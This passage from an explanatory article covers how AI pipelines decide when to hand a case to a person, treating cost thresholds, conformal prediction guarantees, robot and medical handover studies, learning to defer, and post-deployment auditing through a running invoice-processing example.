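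By the same calculation, one more review would prevent a loss of about 24 euros on average, so the company should pay for overtime as long as a review costs less than that. Once the clerks can check all 880 blurred scans, the next review is worth only about 9.50 euros.

When time is short and mistakes differ in cost, the clerks should rank invoices by risk multiplied by the cost of a mistake. An invoice with a 2% risk of losing 2,000 euros (40 euros on average) should come before one with a 10% risk of losing 50 euros (5 euros on average). If some reviews take much longer than others, the company should also divide this expected loss by the review time.

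### A threshold from a permitted miss rate

The harm from a missed failure is harder to quantify when someone could be hurt. The builder can instead decide what share of failures the alarm may miss and use conformal prediction to find a threshold. Luo, Zhao and colleagues developed this approach for robots and driver warnings in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021).

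Suppose the company has 99 past failures that it did not use to train the predictor, and permits a miss rate of 10%. It sorts these failures by predicted risk and flags every new invoice that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Suppose a new invoice will fail, and we sort its score together with those of the 99 past failures. If the new failure resembles the past ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The alarm misses it only if it scores below the tenth-lowest past failure. At most nine past failures then score as low, so the new one is in one of the ten lowest places. The chance of that is at most 10 in 100, or 10%.

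For n past failures and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

If k is zero, the alarm has to flag everything. Avoiding this requires at least nine past failures for a miss rate of 10%, and at least 99 for a miss rate of 1%. Luo and colleagues suggest using about 1.5 times the minimum, which is about 30 failures for a miss rate of 5%.

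The threshold depends only on failed cases, so the guarantee still holds if failures become more or less common. The guarantee assumes that old and new failures are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Distribution shift can break this assumption.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded drives, using a model that predicts where other road users will go. They had only 50 to 70 dangerous examples from one collection, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and about 50 from another. The miss rates stayed within the guarantee, and in the first collection the alarm sounded in well under 1% of safe situations. When a simulated robot tried to grip objects, a permitted miss rate of 5% led to false alarms on 11% of successful attempts, and raising it to 10% reduced this to 4%.

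The guarantee holds even when the score is useless. When Luo and colleagues replaced the gripping predictor's output with random numbers, the alarm still missed no more failures than allowed, but it flagged 90% to 95% of the successful attempts. A guaranteed miss rate is therefore not evidence of a good predictor unless the false-alarm rate is reported too.

The invoice example has this problem. About 31 of every 99 wrong payments come from the group with a risk of 1.8%, the lowest of the four. The tenth-lowest score would almost certainly be 1.8%, so the alarm would flag all 10,000 invoices. The cost rule sends only 1,430 to a person, but it misses 31% of the failures. To cut that to 10% with fewer than 10,000 reviews, the company needs a feature that separates failures from successes within the large 1.8% group.

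The 10% limit is an average over cases like the past ones, so the miss rate can be higher for some kinds of case. If misread German amounts cause 5% of the failures and the predictor gives all of those failures a low risk, the alarm could miss every one and still keep its overall miss rate under 10%. The company can set a separate threshold for German invoices, but that requires at least nine past failures on German invoices.

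It is also an average over the possible sets of 99 past failures. With any one set, the true miss rate could easily be between 5% and 17%. A company that needs more certainty can use more past failures or a lower threshold.

### Why guarantees for single stages do not add up

Conformal prediction can also be applied to a single stage, which then returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Its set coverage is how often the set contains the right answer. If each of the three invoice stages has a set coverage of 95%, the joint guarantee has to allow for misses that all fall on different invoices, so it is only

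1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%

The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the stages. For a joint guarantee of 95% coverage, each of the three stages would need sets with about 98.3% coverage. The guarantee holds regardless of how the stages' errors overlap, but the sets may be larger than necessary.

*PASC*, a preprint by Varun Kotte from May 2026, sets one threshold for all the stages together. Its procedure has four steps:

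1. For each past case, score how badly the right answer fits at each stage, for example as one minus the probability that the stage gives it.
2. Keep only the highest of the stage scores.
3. Sort these highest scores and choose a threshold, q. With 1,000 past cases and a target of 90%, q is the 901st-lowest.
4. On a new case, let each stage return every answer that scores q or less.

Suppose the right answers on one audited invoice score 0.02 at the text reader, 0.10 at the field extractor and 0.45 at the order matcher. Only the highest score, 0.45, matters, because all three sets contain the right answer exactly when the highest score is no more than q. The ranking proof therefore applies to the highest score just as it does to a single stage's score, and it still assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable. If q is 0.60, each stage returns every answer it gives a probability of at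 least 40%, and the company could call a clerk whenever a stage returns more than one answer or none.

Kotte tested this on three models that find names in a text, link each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assign it one of 18 types. He set the thresholds on 1,000 samples of news text and tested them on 500 more, then on text from Twitter and Wikipedia. The table gives the joint set coverage.

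| Method | News, target 90% | News, target 80% | Twitter, target 90% | Wikipedia, target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each stage | 86.5% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| Bonferroni correction | 93.4% | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |
| *PASC* | 96.4% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |

With a 90% target on news text, all three methods returned sets averaging 1.083 answers, so *PASC* seems to have achieved more with sets of the same size. But the results fit its theorem badly. With 1,000 past cases, average coverage should be between 90% and 90.1% unless many scores are tied. Ties could explain the 96.4%, but not why coverage fell below the 80% target.

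That shortfall more likely arose because the past and test samples differed. With its own 90% threshold, the name finder reached only 86.0%, but it averaged 90.2% when Kotte repeatedly shuffled the two samples together. Most of the shortfall with separate thresholds therefore also came from this one stage rather than from errors adding up. In another test, separate thresholds fell to 53% with six stages, but the stages were artificial and the result mainly reflects the arithmetic of 0.9⁶.

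More seriously, the appendix calculates the scores from each stage's own top answer, not from the correct one. If the experiments did the same, the percentages show how often all the stages were confident enough, not how often their sets contained the correct answers. The theorem is sound, but these tests are weak evidence that the method works on real errors.

Even perfect joint set coverage would not guarantee a correct payment, as the German invoice for 1.250 euros shows. A company with a few dozen wrong payments on record would do better to apply the method of Luo and colleagues to the failure predictor's score, since that directly bounds the missed end-to-end failures. Joint sets require audited answers from every stage but no failed payments, so they are more useful when there are few recorded failures. They are also more useful when the clerk would benefit from a short list of possible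 answers.

### KnowNo

Robotics researchers had already used prediction sets to decide when to call a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one of them metal.

A language model first writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each option's letter serves as that option's score. Conformal prediction uses past instructions with known answers to set a minimum score, and the options that reach it form a set. The robot carries out the action if the set holds only one, and asks a person to choose if it holds more.

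If the person always chooses correctly, the plan can fail only when the right action is missing from the set. So if the set includes the right action for 85% of plans, at least 85% of plans will succeed. Ren and colleagues used 400 past examples and tightened the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of such collections of 400 examples, not just on average across them.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores a whole sequence by the lowest probability given to the right action at any step. *PASC*'s use of the highest score is the same idea, because the lowest probability marks the worst fit. KnowNo also guarantees that the sets at every step contain the right action. This is joint coverage of several stages, which *PASC* says KnowNo does not handle, so *PASC*'s claim of novelty is too strong.

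Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method on real robots. The simpler method adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a limit.

| Test | Target | Plans that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting toy food, simpler method | None guaranteed | 76% | 72% | 72% |
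| Sorting toy food, no help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler method | None guaranteed | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the simpler method while achieving the same share of successful plans, but the food-sorting robot still needed help at some point in 92% of its runs. That would be acceptable in a trial but tiresome in everyday use.

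The kitchen results also show that a guarantee for one stage does not cover the whole system. The plans met the 85% target, but only 76% of the tasks succeeded. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. Ren and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations and propose including perception and movement in later versions. A full-stack version would set the threshold based on whether the robot completes the task.

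As with the random score in the gripping test, a weaker model leads to more requests for help but doesn't break the guarantee. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two letters in the multiple-choice question, yet 87% of its plans succeeded because KnowNo asked for help 86% of the time. Ren and colleagues ran this comparison without a physical robot.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys later methods that extend this approach. Some separate ambiguous instructions from difficult ones, some revise plans when an assumption fails, and some combine the uncertainty of single steps with that of the whole run in agents that use websites. Separating ambiguity from difficulty matters for handover because a person can easily say which bowl they meant but may not know how to plan a difficult task.

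Other researchers have changed the scores or the setting. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) trains the score to adapt to the situation, aiming to keep the guarantee while returning smaller sets, which should mean fewer questions. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate by following instructions in ordinary language.

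A robot's movement can also invalidate its threshold, because people change course in response. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that a fixed safety distance, calculated from people walking without a robot nearby, loses its guarantee once a robot is moving among them. The paper's method simulates how people would react to each new plan and recalculates the distance, so the protection depends on how closely the simulated people match real ones.

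## Handing a flagged case to a person

The cost rule and KnowNo's guarantee both assume that the person who receives a flagged case gets it right. That person needs enough time, the evidence behind the alarm and the authority to act. The system also needs a safe state in which to wait for the answer.

### What a handover needs

A flagged invoice due in ten days can safely wait in a queue overnight. The alert should show the clerk why it was flagged, for example with a close-up of the doubtful digit next to the two open orders it could match. The clerk also needs permission to change the payment, stop it or ask the supplier for a clean copy. If the software pays anyway when nobody has answered by evening, the system has no safe state, and wrong payments will go out on busy days.

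A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 13 metres a second, so even the seven-second warning in Kuhn's study leaves less than 100 metres. The driver has to spend part of those seven seconds working out what is wrong. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, list situations in which handing over would do harm, including medical emergencies, collision detection and aircraft autopilots. In such cases, they suggest telling whoever is already in charge about the uncertainty, or using it to trigger a fixed rule.

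Waiting can also make a later handover less useful. *Interpretable learning-to-defer for sequential decision-making* compares the expected value of calling an expert now with that of calling one later, for example when a treatment might have unexpected side effects. The method hands over early if waiting would not improve the long-term outcome.

Putting a system in a safe state does not prevent a failure if the person it asks gives the wrong answer. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car passed the bus, without crashing, while the bus's stop arms were still out. Waymo had recalled its vehicles a month earlier, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes, according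 to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). One remedy would be to require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, though this would hold up traffic more often.

### A surgical robot that calls for help

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested a handover on a surgical robot working on animal tissue in a laboratory. The robot grips a piece of tissue and tries to pull it into a target shape. Five neural networks, trained on simulated box-shaped objects, each suggest the next movement, and the robot makes the average of the five.

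The spread of the five suggestions usually fell further at the start of successful attempts than of failed ones, although its size hardly differed between the two. If the spread does not fall far enough, the system calls a person, who finishes the task by remote control. Calling early probably helps the person, since the robot has had little time to pull the tissue out of shape.

The researchers set the thresholds using 30 trials on chicken. They then ran 40 more, half on chicken and half on bovine tissue, without adjusting the thresholds for the new tissue. The robot alone would have failed in 21 of the 40.

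| Alarm based on the spread in | Failures missed, out of 21 | False alarms, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 2 | 8 |
| Either | 1 | 9 |

With the position alarm, the failure rate of robot and person together fell from 52.5% to 5%. The alarm was right in 18 of the 20 trials on bovine tissue and 16 of the 20 on chicken, so there was no sign that the unfamiliar tissue made it less accurate. But the alarm missed two of only 21 failures, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

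The position alarm called a person in 23 of the 40 trials, so the robot worked alone in 17, or 42.5%. The paper's claim that the robot could work alone in about 79% of trials is based only on the 19 trials in which it would have succeeded.

The 5% failure rate also depends on the person completing every flagged task. That was likely here, because each target was a shape that someone had already pulled the tissue into by remote control. A surgeon in a real operation has no assurance that the tissue can reach the target shape.

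A false alarm can do harm by distracting a surgeon from another patient. Thompson and colleagues therefore choose the threshold that minimises

missed failures + q × false alarms

where q is the chance that a false alarm causes a failure elsewhere. In the table, the position alarm scores 2 + 4q and the alarm for either spread scores 1 + 9q. The more sensitive alarm is better only if q is below 20%.

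The position threshold transferred less well to a new task, in which a person controlled one robot arm and the networks controlled the other. In ten trials, the position alarm triggered seven requests for help, only one of which was necessary. The rotation alarm triggered only the necessary one.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Suppose the invoice company's clerks catch 80% of the wrong payments they review. Reviewing an invoice with risk p then saves 0.8 × 200 × p euros on average, so it pays when

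p > 4 / (0.8 × 200) = 2.5%

The three groups above this threshold are the same as with perfect reviewers, so the clerks still review 1,430 invoices. They catch about 275 of the 344 wrong payments in those invoices and miss 69. Another 154 are among the unflagged invoices, which leaves 223 wrong payments in total. The total cost is about 50,300 euros, up from 36,500. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices would cost about 59,900 euros.

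Clerks can also spoil correct payments. If they do this to 1% of the correct payments they review, the break-even risk rises to about 3.7%. At 4%, they would correct 21 payments and spoil 21 among the 550 clear scans with disagreement, so the company would pay 2,200 euros for those reviews without reducing the number of wrong payments.

Clerks may catch a smaller share of errors in the cases the alarm flags than their average catch rate suggests. Suppose they catch 95% of wrong payments from clear scans but only 40% from blurred ones, because they can't read the blurred scans either. They would then catch about 152 of the 344, and the total cost would rise to about 75,000 euros. The company could check for this by adding known wrong payments from both clear and blurred scans to the queue and counting how many of each the clerks catch. Testing clerks on ordinary invoices would not reveal the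 problem.

People can also trust a system too much or too little. Ruggieri and Pugnana summarise a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people used a model's risk scores to make predictions. The participants could not judge the accuracy of the model's predictions or their own, and did not adjust their trust to the model's performance. In a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues, people did better when they were told that the system had deferred a case but were not shown its prediction.

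That is another reason to let clerks enter a payment before they see the system's proposal. If the alarm has to show candidate orders, it should not mark which one the system ranked highest.

### Judging the person and the system together

Most tests of uncertainty measures stop when the model declines to answer. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (Konuk, Welch and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) also counts the errors of the doctors who take over. The study used 17,119 ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients. Sixty-six doctors assessed the examinations, giving about 14 assessments per examination.

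The model handles the cases it is certain about, and a doctor decides the rest. For each coverage, the share of cases the model handles, the framework calculates

joint error rate = model's errors + doctors' errors

with both as shares of all patients. At 100% coverage this is the model's error rate, and at 0% it is the doctors'. If the certainty score is useless, the joint error rate follows a straight line between the two. A good score can bring it below both.

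The doctors also made more errors on the patients the model was uncertain about. But when the model's certainty fell below some threshold, the doctors were more accurate than the model, so referring those patients helped. Referring too many made the results worse.

In the invoice system, for example, suppose a clerk enters each flagged payment from scratch and gets 3% wrong on clear scans and 20% wrong on blurred ones.

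| Invoices given to clerks | Coverage | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 498 |
| Blurred with disagreement | 97.2% | 308 |
| All blurred scans | 91.2% | 356 |
| All blurred scans and all with disagreement | 85.7% | 347 |
| All | 0% | 450 |

The best choice in this table is to hand over only 280 invoices. Handing over the other 600 blurred scans as well adds about 48 wrong payments, because the system gets 11.9% of them wrong and the clerks get 20%. A predictor that ranks invoices perfectly by risk would not reveal this, because it contains no information about the clerks.

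In the ultrasound study, every combination of model and doctors did better than the doctors alone and the model alone at its best coverage. On images from unfamiliar devices, the joint system's F1 score, which balances missed tumours against false alarms, was about 4% higher than that of either the doctors or the model. The joint system also needed 75% less of the doctors' time. On familiar data, an ordinary network's confidence score did about as well as more elaborate measures.

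A hospital may not achieve these gains, because it would have to choose the coverage in advance. On familiar data, the best coverage was 60% for one method and 95% for another. Konuk and colleagues also warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new hospital or device. The joint system needed more help from doctors in those settings.

### Other ways to respond

The simplest response to a flagged case is to abstain rather than call a person, but this leaves the case undecided. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite evidence that abstaining can widen the gaps in accuracy between social groups even when average accuracy improves. People whose cases the system abstains on may also wait longer for a decision. In the invoice system, small foreign suppliers whose invoices have unusual layouts might regularly be paid late.

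Taking another measurement makes sense when the input is poor, as when a voice assistant asks the user to repeat a sentence. If the company got clean copies of the 280 blurred invoices with disagreement, the risk for those invoices might fall from 88.1% to 4.7%, the risk for clear scans with disagreement. That would leave about 13 wrong payments instead of 247. This is the best case, because those invoices may also be difficult in other ways.

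A third option is a simpler fallback. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, use the example of one vehicle following another. On a slippery road the leading vehicle takes longer to stop, so the follower can safely leave a shorter gap. If its brakes are strong enough, the leader's stopping distance in metres is

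speed² / (2 × 9.81 × grip)

At 20 metres a second, this is about 41 metres with a grip of 0.5 and 23 metres with a grip of 0.9. If a model estimates 0.5 when the grip is 0.9, the gap will be 18 metres too short. When the estimate is too uncertain, the software replaces it with the highest grip the vehicle could encounter. The uncertainty threshold can depend on the situation, since a collision at low speed does less damage.

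If several inputs are uncertain, setting a separate limit for each can trigger the fallback unnecessarily. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and then checking the safe distance. This works without a person but requires a default that is safe in every case. An invoice has no safe default amount, but holding the payment is usually safe.

### TRIAGE

*TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot does better if it responds differently to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A simulated robot arm has to grasp and lift a cube. The researchers add noise to the arm's sensors, make the cube twice as heavy, or do both.

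The aleatoric signal is the Mahalanobis distance between the current sensor readings and those from normal runs. When this distance is large, the system averages five new readings. For the epistemic signal, five networks predict how the readings will change after each movement, and the system compares their average prediction with the actual change. A large error suggests that the arm or the cube is behaving in an unfamiliar way, so the system reduces the robot's next command by 30%. The researchers also trained the networks on noisy readings so that sensor noise alone would rarely set off this signal.

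They ran 1,000 attempts for each method and condition. The table gives the success rates.

| Method | No disturbance | Noisy sensors | Heavier cube | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 100% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Always average readings | 97.4% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| Always reduce commands | 88.6% | 58.4% | 78.3% | 50.2% |
| Both responses if either signal is high | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
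| Separate response to each signal | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

With both disturbances present, separate responses succeeded 21 percentage points more often than the combined method. With only the heavier cube, the combined method did worse than no response at all, so the wrong response can do harm. Kumar and colleagues describe the combined method as using a single score, but it checks the same two signals and applies both responses if either is high. The experiment therefore shows that matching the response to the signal helps, but it does not test a score that adds the two signals together.

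The sensor recovery also relied on the simulator, because the program produced each new reading by adding fresh random noise to the simulator's exact positions and speeds. A real robot doesn't have these exact values, and if its sensor is badly calibrated, five readings may all contain the same error. The researchers attribute the harm from unnecessary averaging to artefacts of this resampling, so the simulator may also explain part of the combined method's poor performance. They suggest that a real robot could use a filter to clean up its readings, but they did not test one on the arm.

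The labels need some caution too, because the Mahalanobis distance usually measures epistemic uncertainty. If the cube were in an unusual place, the distance could be high even with perfect sensors, and averaging more readings would not help.

No person takes part in TRIAGE, but the invoice company could use the same idea to decide when to involve one. Once it has checked that each remedy works on past failures, it could request a new copy of a poor scan automatically and send an unfamiliar layout straight to a clerk.

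### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a model to assign each case to the system or a person, depending on which is more likely to be right. In the example where clerks enter payments from scratch, the model would send clerks the invoices with disagreement, whether blurred or clear, and leave the other blurred scans to the system. That would leave about 298 wrong payments, versus 308 for the best choice based on risk alone.

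To achieve this gain, the model has to learn how people perform. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) points out that such methods need many labelled cases, including experts' decisions, and are closely tied to the experts in the training data. If a clerk who reads German leaves, the model may keep sending German invoices to a team that can no longer read them. The paper proposes using conformal prediction to decide when to defer, without training a separate deferral model.

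Changes in the cases also cause problems. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five uncertainty measures on 101,442 eye images, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the rest should rise. With the learned methods, accuracy rose at first but began to fall once one method had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have misclassified them.

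When the researchers added noise to the images, that method's accuracy on the images it did not defer fell at every deferral rate. Only two of the five uncertainty measures still worked as expected, and dropout had performed badly even on the original images. On images from a new camera, none of the models classified well enough to make a test of deferral meaningful.

These results favour uncertainty measures, but the study included no doctors to take the deferred cases. It measured only how well each model did on the images it kept, so it could not show the main advantage of learning to defer, which is identifying the cases where people do better. It also covered only two learned methods and one main dataset.

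Later work combines the two approaches. Pearson's thesis on fraud detection, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), describes a system that first checks whether a case resembles past fraud or past legitimate cases. If it resembles neither, the system sends it to the person with the best average record. Familiar cases go through learned deferral. The system assigns a whole batch of cases at once to stay within each person's capacity. The thesis used a synthetic version of a real fraud dataset, with one million records covering eight months. The journal paper that followed, of the same title (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026), reports that the general approach of switching policy according to epistemic uncertainty outperformed existing methods.

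Sending every unfamiliar case to a person may still be too cautious. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that an algorithm may outperform people on some unfamiliar cases, especially those close to its training data, so it tunes how unfamiliar a case must be before it goes to a person. The invoice company has a practical reason to do the same. If it buys a German firm, thousands of unfamiliar invoices could arrive in one week, far more than its clerks can check.

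The system can also combine its answer with the person's instead of choosing between them. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the person proposes a set of possible answers and the system refines it. The goal is to keep correct answers that the person proposed and add ones that the person missed. For example, a clerk might list order 4411, and the system might add order 4417.

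When several people are available, the system also has to choose whom to call. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) score each operator on ability, past speed and current workload, and account for how urgent the failure is. In simulations with one operator beside the robot and one working remotely, operators resolved 95% of failures in time with this method, compared with 78% with random allocation.

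Random allocation is easy to beat. In the simulation, the operator beside the robot took at most 50 seconds, and the time limit was always at least 50 seconds. Sending every failure to that operator would therefore have resolved all of them in time, but with a much heavier workload. The invoice company should first try a fixed rule, such as sending German invoices to a clerk who reads German, and use a more complicated method only if it does better.

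## Testing the predictor and keeping it valid

A failure predictor can be wrong, so the company should test it on past invoices that it did not use to train the predictor or set the threshold. It also has to keep testing after deployment, because the stages, the suppliers and the clerks all change.

### What to report before deployment

Suppose the test covers 10,000 invoices in the four groups defined by blur and disagreement, and the outcomes match the predicted risks. The table shows the results at different thresholds.

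| Invoices flagged | Coverage | Failures caught | Alarms that are right | Correct payments flagged | Failure rate among unflagged invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | – | 0% | 5.0% |
| 280 | 97.2% | 50% | 88% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 880 | 91.2% | 64% | 36% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 1,430 | 85.7% | 69% | 24% | 11.4% | 1.8% |

The last row shows the 2% threshold from the cost calculation. At this threshold, the predictor catches 69% of the failures, 24% of its alarms are right, and 1.8% of the unflagged invoices still fail. The false alarms are acceptable because a review costs 4 euros and a wrong payment costs 200.

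Judging predictors by accuracy would lead the company to the wrong choice. At the 2% threshold, the predictor is right on 87.6% of the 10,000 invoices (344 failures flagged and 8,416 correct payments left alone). A predictor that never raises an alarm is right on 95% of them but catches no failures. If only one payment in 1,000 were wrong, that predictor would be 99.9% accurate.

The AUROC avoids this problem, but it doesn't reflect how rare failures are. It is about 0.82 here, and it would stay at 0.82 if wrong payments became ten times rarer and the predictor ranked them equally well, even though the share of alarms that are right would fall from 24% to about 3%. The clerks would probably then stop taking the alarms seriously.

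Plotting the last column of the table against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes as a common way to assess models that may decline to answer. The curve is useful to the owner of a system, but it reflects the quality of both the predictor and the system. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that a more accurate model can have a lower curve even if its failures are no easier to detect. If the company buys a better text reader, fewer unflagged invoices will fail, even if the predictor has not improved.

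Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that one confident failure can affect this area far too much, because at low coverage there are few other cases to outweigh it. The paper instead measures undetected failures as a share of all cases. At the 2% threshold, that share is 154 in 10,000, or about 1.5%.

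The company should also check calibration by comparing predicted and actual failures in each group. The predicted count is 26 wrong payments among the 550 clear scans with disagreement. Chance could easily produce a count from 16 to 36, so 30 wrong payments would not be a reason to change the predictor, but 60 would.

### Warning time

An alarm has to come early enough for someone to act on it. For an invoice, the warning time runs from the alarm until the company pays. A median warning time of five days would be misleading if a tenth of the alarms came on the due date, so the company should also report how many alarms give the clerks at least one working day to act.

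Robots have much less time. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether alarms for simulated robot arms came in time. They saved the state of each run every few steps, restarted it many times from each saved point, and compared continuing the run with switching to a scripted recovery, in which the arm stops, releases anything it is holding and pulls back.

One robot model failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of these contained any point from which continuing was likely to succeed at least half the time. When the robot could either continue or switch to the recovery script, 34 runs contained such a point, and the last one typically came around step 64 of 220. A monitor that detected lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but its alarm came at step 133 on average.

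They also calculated whether stopping the robot and starting again would save time. Even with a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, unnecessary restarts would take more time than the detector saved if false alarms occurred on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. For the progress monitor, the highest acceptable rate was about 1% with one robot model and 0.5% with the other, but its actual rate was about 7% with both. The acceptable rates are so low partly because every failure in the simulations was a run that ran out of time, so stopping early saved only time. An alarm would be worth much more if failures broke things.

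Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had two other findings that apply to almost any test of a predictor. First, they set the progress monitor's threshold for 5% false alarms on one set of runs and got 7% on another. For a monitor based on the robot model's internal numbers, the rate rose from 5% to 26.5%. The company should therefore report the false-alarm rate measured on separate data, not its target. Second, every failed run reached the time limit, so counting steps alone gave a perfect AUROC of 1. When they used only the early part of each run, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

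### Judging a model and its monitor together

*Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* argues that a model's accuracy on cases its monitor rejects is irrelevant, because the system never uses those answers. The study therefore measures accuracy only on accepted cases, together with the share of cases the monitor accepts. It combines the two in a harmonic mean, which it calls the S-score:

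S = 2 / (1 / accuracy on accepted cases + 1 / share accepted)

The study sets the threshold by choosing how many correct answers the monitor may reject on ordinary data. It advises against choosing the threshold with a score such as F1, which also depends on the failures caught, because future failures may not resemble known ones. This is sensible for a new system, but a company with several hundred recorded failures would waste information by ignoring them, even though those records will not include new kinds of failure.

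The study tested monitors on four kinds of image. The table shows the results for handwritten digits, with an ordinary network's top probability as the measure of confidence.

| Digits | Permitted false alarms | Accuracy without monitor | Share accepted | Accuracy on accepted digits | S-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 96% | 99% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Normal | 10% | 96% | 88% | 99% | 0.93 |
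| Corrupted | 1% | 74% | 82% | 84% | 0.83 |
| Corrupted | 10% | 74% | 48% | 96% | 0.64 |

On corrupted digits, the stricter monitor cut wrong answers from 26 per 100 digits to about two, but it rejected 52 of the 100. The network had read about 28 of those 52 correctly, so the monitor rejected 38% of the network's correct answers. A threshold that allows 10% false alarms on normal data can therefore produce far more when conditions change.

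The S-score gives equal weight to accuracy and acceptance, which is wrong for many systems. On corrupted digits, it ranks the lenient monitor higher, even though that monitor lets through about 13 wrong answers in every 100 digits. In the invoice example, the 2% threshold scores 0.915, while paying every invoice without any alarm scores 0.974. The study also gives a version with adjustable weights, but a company that knows its costs should use those costs instead. Accuracy and acceptance are still worth reporting separately, because together they describe what the owner gets.

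All of these tests used single classifiers. For an invoice pipeline, accuracy on accepted cases would be the share of unflagged invoices that the company pays correctly.

### Audits after deployment

Once the system is running, clerks see the flagged invoices anyway, so the company can compare predicted and actual failures among those at no extra cost. It learns much less about the unflagged ones unless it checks some at random. Suppose it checks 1,000 of these and finds 18 wrong payments. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

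p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share found wrong and n is the number of checks. With p = 0.018 and n = 1,000, the interval is roughly 1.0% to 2.6%. Among 8,570 unflagged invoices, that means anywhere from about 85 to 225 wrong payments.

If the audit finds no failures, the formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. The upper bound on the failure rate is instead about 3/n, by the same calculation as for failure-free test miles. Finding no failures in 300 checks means the failure rate is probably below 1%, and finding none in 1,000 means it is probably below 0.3%.

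The size of the audit determines what changes it can detect. If the failure rate among unflagged invoices doubled from 1.8% to 3.6%, an audit of 1,000 would find about 36 failures, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.8%, which is clearly above the old rate. An audit of 100 would find three or four failures instead of one or two, which is too small a difference to show whether the rate had changed. At 4 euros a check, the larger audit costs 4,000 euros. The company could spread the checks over several months, but it would then take longer to notice a sudden change.

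### When a stage changes

A vendor's update can change what a stage's scores mean. Suppose the old text reader gave smudged digits a score of about 0.6, and the new one gives them 0.9 but misreads them just as often. The failure predictor learned to treat 0.9 as safe, so it stops flagging invoices with smudged digits.

The most visible sign is a sudden change in a stage's scores, or in the share of invoices flagged, on the day of the update. If the alarm normally flags 14% of invoices but flags 6% the day after a new reader arrives, a change in the invoices is unlikely to be the reason. But the scores can become worse at separating correct results from incorrect ones while keeping the same overall distribution, and you would need labelled cases to detect that.

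The best remedy is to test the new version before switching to it. The company can run 2,000 old invoices with known correct payments through the new reader and the later stages. If the failure rate is still about 5%, this should produce about 100 new failures, and the company won't have to wait three months for suppliers to complain. It can then check the predictor's ranking and calibration, and retrain it if necessary.

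If the predictor no longer ranks cases correctly, moving the threshold would not be enough, because it doesn't change their order. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues studied this problem in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), using 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained a failure monitor on ten runs of one task, then tested it on another task with the version of the robot model trained for that task. The monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

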